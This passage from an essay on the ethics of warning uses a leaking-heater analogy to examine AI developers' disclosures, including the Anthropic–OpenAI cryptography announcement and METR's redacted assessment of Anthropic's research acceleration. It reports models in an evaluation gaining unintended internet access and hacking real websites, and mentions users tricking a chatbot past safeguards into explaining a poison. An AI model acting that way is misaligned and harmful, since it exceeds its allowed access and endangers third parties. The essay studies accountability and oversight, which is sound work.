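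Holley is right that Carson's rule needs judgement too. Every gas heater is a potential hazard, and if a firm wrote to its customers about every minor fault, they would soon stop reading its letters. But Holley's rule, as he states it, concerns the decision to buy, and the heater's owners made that decision two years before the test. Carson's rule fits the case better, provided that people remain customers after they have paid. If they don't, a critic would have to argue that a manufacturer's role continues for as long as people use what it sold.

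The table applies both measures of strictness to the heater case. The entries are rough judgements and assume that a warning would probably save the family.

| Silent party | Why it should warn | Cost it must bear | What could override the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | He can prevent deaths at moderate cost | Postage, lost leave and trouble at work, but probably not his home or savings | Rescuing two other people |
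| Maker | It created the danger and sold it to the family | The full expense of tracing and writing to its buyers, even if that takes a year's profit | A much larger rescue, perhaps, or the need to kill someone to deliver the warning |
| Reassuring maker | It also encouraged the family to sleep beside the heater | The same, plus the expense and embarrassment of withdrawing its claim as publicly as it made it | Much the same, though harm to its reputation counts for even less |
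| Silencing maker | It must also leave other people's warnings alone | The same, plus any loss that the employee's letter would cause | To justify silencing her, strong evidence that her letter would do more harm than the gas |

### A reason not to look

The law already recognises that firms have a reason to stop testing if they must warn people only about faults they know of. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, sees a similar risk for AI companies that notice signs of violence in users' conversations. If knowledge triggers a legal duty, a company might monitor less to avoid the duty.

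Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have avoided it. Barry and Øverland allow that Bill's earlier failure to help may not increase what he has to do later if he didn't know about the child and nobody could reasonably have expected him to. A director can't use this excuse if he cancels a test because it might reveal something the firm would have to report, since he already suspects that there is something to find.

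This reply works better against the maker than against the outsider. Someone who hears a struggle and doesn't investigate is to blame, but on Barry's view he needn't make very large sacrifices afterwards. A maker that never tests its old heaters is more like the motorist with the unchecked brakes, because its own product is the danger. How much testing it owes depends on what a test costs and how likely it is to find a fault. If a £500 test has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill someone, the firm would spend about £50,000 on testing for each death it prevented, and refusing to spend that would be hard to defend.

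Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only once an AI system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. This would prevent some false alarms, but a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer cases. Blame may not change a company's behaviour if nobody can tell that it chose not to look, so a duty like this needs a second rule about how much a company has to review.

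### When a warning does harm

Sending a warning is an act that can hurt people. Suppose the heater firm's letter arrives in a very cold January. Most owners switch to electric heating, but one elderly man turns his heater off and dies of cold. If the firm killed him by writing, while silence would only have let other people die, the doctrine of doing and allowing harm seems to favour silence. Foot's judge may not have an innocent man executed to save five hostages, and the firm's letter would also sacrifice one person to save several.

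But the judge takes the innocent man's life for other people's benefit, while the letter is meant to protect everyone who receives it, including the elderly man. Before anyone knows which valves will leak, each owner has reason to want the letter if it lowers her overall risk. The letter also leaves the decision to her. The firm can reduce the danger further by telling owners to keep warm some other way and giving them a number to ring. The objection is a good reason to write the letter carefully, but not to withhold it.

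Some warnings are dangerous because other people can learn from them how to cause harm. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

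If the companies had published a working method, criminals could have used it before banks and software makers had time to replace the vulnerable systems. Barry describes knowingly giving others the means to do harm as a particularly problematic way of enabling it. On Barry and Øverland's scale, publishing the method would therefore need a stronger justification than withholding it, which would merely leave people exposed.

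This argument supports keeping the method secret, but it doesn't support hiding the danger. The companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which they said doesn't share the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. People can switch without knowing how the attack works, just as the heater's owners can turn it off without seeing the valve's design.

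Anthropic had more freedom to publish in July 2026, when its researchers used a Claude model to find improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defends careful disclosure in such cases. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, thinks it is essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. For the same reason, secrecy can be justified only for a limited time. If a hostile government may find the same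 weakness next month, withholding the method gains little time, and the people at risk need the advice soon.

Withholding details can also cause harm. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true, since a serious threat needn't be immediate or widespread, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. The companies also didn't name any algorithm, so bitcoin owners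 couldn't tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

Silence before a warning can also mislead people. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) mentioned speculation that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, two of those companies confirmed that they had been. A short delay may still have been justified, but it let at least some outsiders become more confident than they should have been.

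### Telling only those who can fix the fault

A common compromise is to warn the people who can repair a fault first and everyone else later. This makes sense for much of the cryptography that protects the internet, because most users can't replace it themselves. They depend on the companies that write their software and run the websites they visit. Telling the public how an attack works would help attackers more than it would help most users.

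Delaying a public warning makes much less sense for the heater. If the firm wrote only to gas fitters, some families would keep using their heaters for months before a fitter called. Owners can protect themselves without a fitter by turning the heater off, and the warning doesn't help anyone attack them. The firm might first ask the safety regulator for advice on wording, but that could justify a delay of days at most.

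A private warning also doesn't fulfill the duty if the person who receives it does nothing. If the firm tells the regulator about the valve and the regulator loses the letter, the firm has to write to the owners itself once it learns that nobody has told them. It should also choose to warn someone who wants the fault fixed. The NSA, for instance, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret and use it. In this case, however, it publicly called for a faster switch to new encryption.

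Barry and Øverland think Bill may save the child later instead of now, provided he has resolved to do it and waiting adds no danger or distress for her. If the rescue then becomes more expensive, he can't use the extra cost as an excuse. A company that delays a public warning while others repair a fault can rarely be sure that waiting adds no danger, but it can compare that danger with the danger of alerting attackers too soon. If it misjudges and the attack begins early, it should have to do more for the people exposed than a stranger who has only just heard of the fault.

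## What this means for AI developers

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses, they told the public about a particular finding, but most warnings from AI companies are much more general. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they have continued to issue warnings since. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. He wrote in an essay that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

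These companies are not silent, but a heater firm that prints "gas appliances can kill" on every box has still told nobody about the valve. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the valve might be a bad test result, an incident during training, or how fast its unreleased models are improving.

Companies sometimes give both kinds of warning together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Anthropic warned that people might eventually lose control of AI and disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations supported Anthropic's decision to warn about self-improving AI but argued that the company understated the risks.

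### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One well-documented dispute about an omission concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research. Many people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up work on the next until people can't keep up. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

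In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it hadn't met the threshold.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks from mid-August examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

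On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

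Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

### Whether the developer has made the danger

The heater's maker owes its customers more than a stranger does because it put them in danger. Whether an AI developer has done the same depends on how the harm comes about.

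Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and then poisons somebody. The servant in Bennett's example carried the poisoned food innocently, so the poisoner still did the killing. The chatbot's user chooses to kill, so it is more natural to say that the developer enabled the death. But the developer supplied the means, so it is not in the outsider's position. If it learns how users get past the safeguards and leaves the model running unchanged, it keeps supplying the means. A public warning could teach the trick to other poisoners, and their potential victims could do little with it, so it may not be the best response. The developer should fix the model and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

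Sometimes an AI system does something nobody asked for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that during an evaluation run by Anthropic, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic was running the evaluation, so it can't blame a malicious customer.

Woollard's 2023 paper on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, examines the distinction between doing and allowing harm for machines, whose designers settle much of their behaviour before anybody uses them. Her earlier point that a gunman makes his own property do harm didn't apply to the heater, which the family owned, but it does apply to a model that a developer owns and runs on its own servers. If the model breaks into a website while carrying out a harmless request, the developer's property does the damage, and the user is more like the family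 who lit the heater to keep warm. A model that anyone can download is closer to the heater. Its developer can't switch off the copies, so a warning may be all the developer can still offer.

The developer trained the system to choose as it does, which weakens the objection that the system chose to break in just as the poisoner chose to kill. Parents also shape their children's choices, and we don't usually say that they do whatever harm their grown children do. But a developer, unlike a parent, owns the system and rents out thousands of copies of it.

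The dispute over the August report is harder to classify, because the system that people fear most doesn't exist yet. If METR and Anthropic were right about the July models, those models weren't endangering anyone that summer the way a leaking heater would. A better comparison is Unruh's drunk driver, who already owes it to other people to book a taxi before he goes out. Warning everyone on his street that he planned to drive home drunk wouldn't be enough. Similarly, a developer that expects its next system to be dangerous shouldn't build it until it knows how to make it safe, even if it warns people.

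If the developer goes ahead anyway, it owes people a warning as well. Governments, hospitals and banks need time to prepare, and how much time they have depends on how fast the research is moving. That pace is one of the few facts about an unbuilt system that people can already use. The developer also can't claim that the danger lies entirely in the future. It uses each model to help build the next, so it is keeping a process going, and on Foot's account it would be an agent of any harm that process ended in.

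### What the August report left out

According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its August report, which METR read, than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

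"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and the difference between them is large. A rough calculation by Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the project, helps show why. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speedup of about four to nine times.

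On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.2 would correspond to researchers working less than twice as fast. So a reader who guessed 1.2 from the public sentence could have badly misjudged how much AI was already contributing.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its best estimate was below two, and it thought that estimate was probably too high. It also wrote in the public report that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had described signs of faster automated research and had revealed a powerful internal model that it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld. Outsiders could compare the two versions only because Anthropic showed METR the private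 one. METR's estimate of a doubling is for October, so it doesn't by itself show that a statement about July was misleading.

Still, Anthropic had set its threshold at two, so readers most needed to know whether the speed-up was just under two or well under it. The company had an estimate but left it out. That looks like a half-truth, though a mild one, because by admitting lower confidence the company warned careful readers not to rely too much on its answer.

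The redactions in METR's assessment are a different sort of omission. METR told readers that evidence was missing and described, as far as it could, what it had been unable to discuss. Disclosing redactions in this way leaves people without some information but doesn't give them a false belief. The company may still be wrong to withhold the information if people need it and there is no good reason to keep it from them.

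A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify, but called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

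AI developers have some reason not to publish evidence that a certain technique speeds up AI research, because the evidence may also teach the technique to a rival. If the danger is that everyone is moving too fast, publishing it could make the danger worse. The heater firm's employee, by contrast, could tell people about the leak without publishing the design of a new valve.

This argument supports keeping the evidence only from people who would use or spread it. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons not to publish material don't rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in private. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the evidence, and if it feared a leak from the committee, it could let members read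 the evidence under supervision instead of sending a copy.

Cicero would ask whether Anthropic wanted people to stay ignorant for its own profit. The redactions at least partly fit his definition of concealment, since Anthropic says the information is commercially valuable. The understated speed-up fits less well, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would usually be pleased to hear that its products were improving faster.

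### Thresholds and false confidence

A company that publishes a threshold and then reports whether it has crossed it is acting much like the heater firm that sends out registration cards. People who trust the company can take "not yet met" as a reason to relax, just as an owner with a card is reassured when a winter passes without a warning letter.

Changing the threshold can mislead people who remember the old one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to cause harm, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might give such people significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. Someone who hears only that the models are below the threshold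 may feel safer than they should. Anthropic published the new wording, so people can avoid this mistake, but most won't compare two versions of a safety policy. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a real danger even if no model has technically crossed it. Readers who share his attitude are harder to mislead, but they also learn less when a company reports that its models are below its threshold.

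A report can encourage too much confidence even when its conclusion is correct. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the February report alone. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

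METR's findings in November surprised many people who follow AI closely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how those findings changed the forecasts of the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Before the findings, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

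It is less clear that the August report misled the forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The forecasters had their own reasons for expecting slower progress, just as many families would have trusted the heater without any encouragement from its maker. But if Anthropic had published "just below two" in August, the forecasters would have had nearly three months' more notice.

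The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

### Researchers outside the company

Suppose an academic works out from public test scores that a company's research has doubled in speed. She is in the same position as the engineer who saw the heater's test result. She should publish if that takes a few weeks' work, but she probably doesn't have to sacrifice her career to do it, because she didn't create the danger and nobody is counting on her to report it.

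METR's evaluators have more responsibility than she does. They didn't build the models, and according to Chan and Huamani, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their systems. But governments and journalists look to METR for warnings and can take its silence as reassurance. If METR found a serious danger and said nothing, it would be a little like the lighthouse that went dark.

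The evaluators also saw the data only because METR had agreed to let Anthropic make redactions. If they published the redacted evidence, they would break that agreement and might never see such data again, which would make it harder to warn anyone later. This is a good reason to keep the agreement in ordinary circumstances, but it wouldn't be enough if the redacted evidence showed that a system already in use was about to kill people.

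METR had prepared for part of this problem by keeping the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Brinsa reports METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If METR had agreed to hide the redactions, it would have lent its reputation to a document that Anthropic had secretly edited.

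### Whether a more specific warning would help

Mowshowitz thinks people had no excuse for being surprised in November, because employees with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that dangerous AI was close. Many people are already worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% said the reverse. About 57% rated AI's risks to society as high.

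But people can worry about AI because of lost jobs or faked videos without knowing how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. A general warning also gives them little idea of what to do, or when. A family that knows gas appliances can kill still has no particular reason to turn this heater off tonight. Even Kokotajlo, who had been warning about AI for years, brought his forecast forward sharply after METR published its findings. Mowshowitz's complaint is fairer when applied to officials who could have prepared based on the general warnings and didn't, since a missing figure doesn't fully excuse them.

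People may also doubt a company's warnings about its own product. When a developer says its AI may become too powerful to control, it implies that the AI is powerful, which sounds like advertising. Anthropic was making such claims shortly before what might be the largest share sale in history.

The objection that a company's warnings are just sales talk is stronger against vague warnings than specific ones. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's next system will be seriously dangerous. If the company would issue a general warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing the warning should raise that estimate only to about 11%. Now suppose the company lets independent evaluators check its internal evidence. If they would confirm a specific danger 60% of the time when it is real and only 3% of the time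 when it isn't, their confirmation should raise the estimate from 10% to about 69%. So a company whose warnings are dismissed as sales talk has a reason to release more evidence. Heavy redactions make the evidence less useful, because readers can then check only that the evaluators were convinced.

It is also a weak defence for a developer to say that its silence makes no difference because several companies are building similar systems. The directors of the leather spray firm tried a version of this defence and lost. It is even weaker when the complaint is about withheld information. If Anthropic stopped building a system, a competitor might build something similar a few months later, but no competitor could have published Anthropic's internal data. People could also learn something about the rest of the industry from those data, because other companies may be using AI in much the same way.

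Candour can put a company at a disadvantage. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented, so it presumably had no comparable data for criticising other companies. If people blame only the developer that gives evaluators access, other developers will learn to refuse it. This is a good reason to want rules that apply to every large developer, though it doesn't excuse what Anthropic omitted.

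### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

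SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It therefore restricts half-truths more than silence, as American securities law does. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

Neither law specifically requires a company to publish how much AI is speeding up its research. A speed-up doesn't count as a safety incident, even though it may shorten the time people have to prepare for one. A company can include a threshold for speed-ups in its framework, but it chooses the threshold and can change it later. The summaries about internal models go to state officials, so the public may learn nothing from them. A fault that might kill only one family is too small to count as a catastrophic risk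 under SB 53.

Anthropic wants the law to go further. White told the committee that Amodei had just published an essay with five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to see the kind of evidence Anthropic had just refused to show Parliament.
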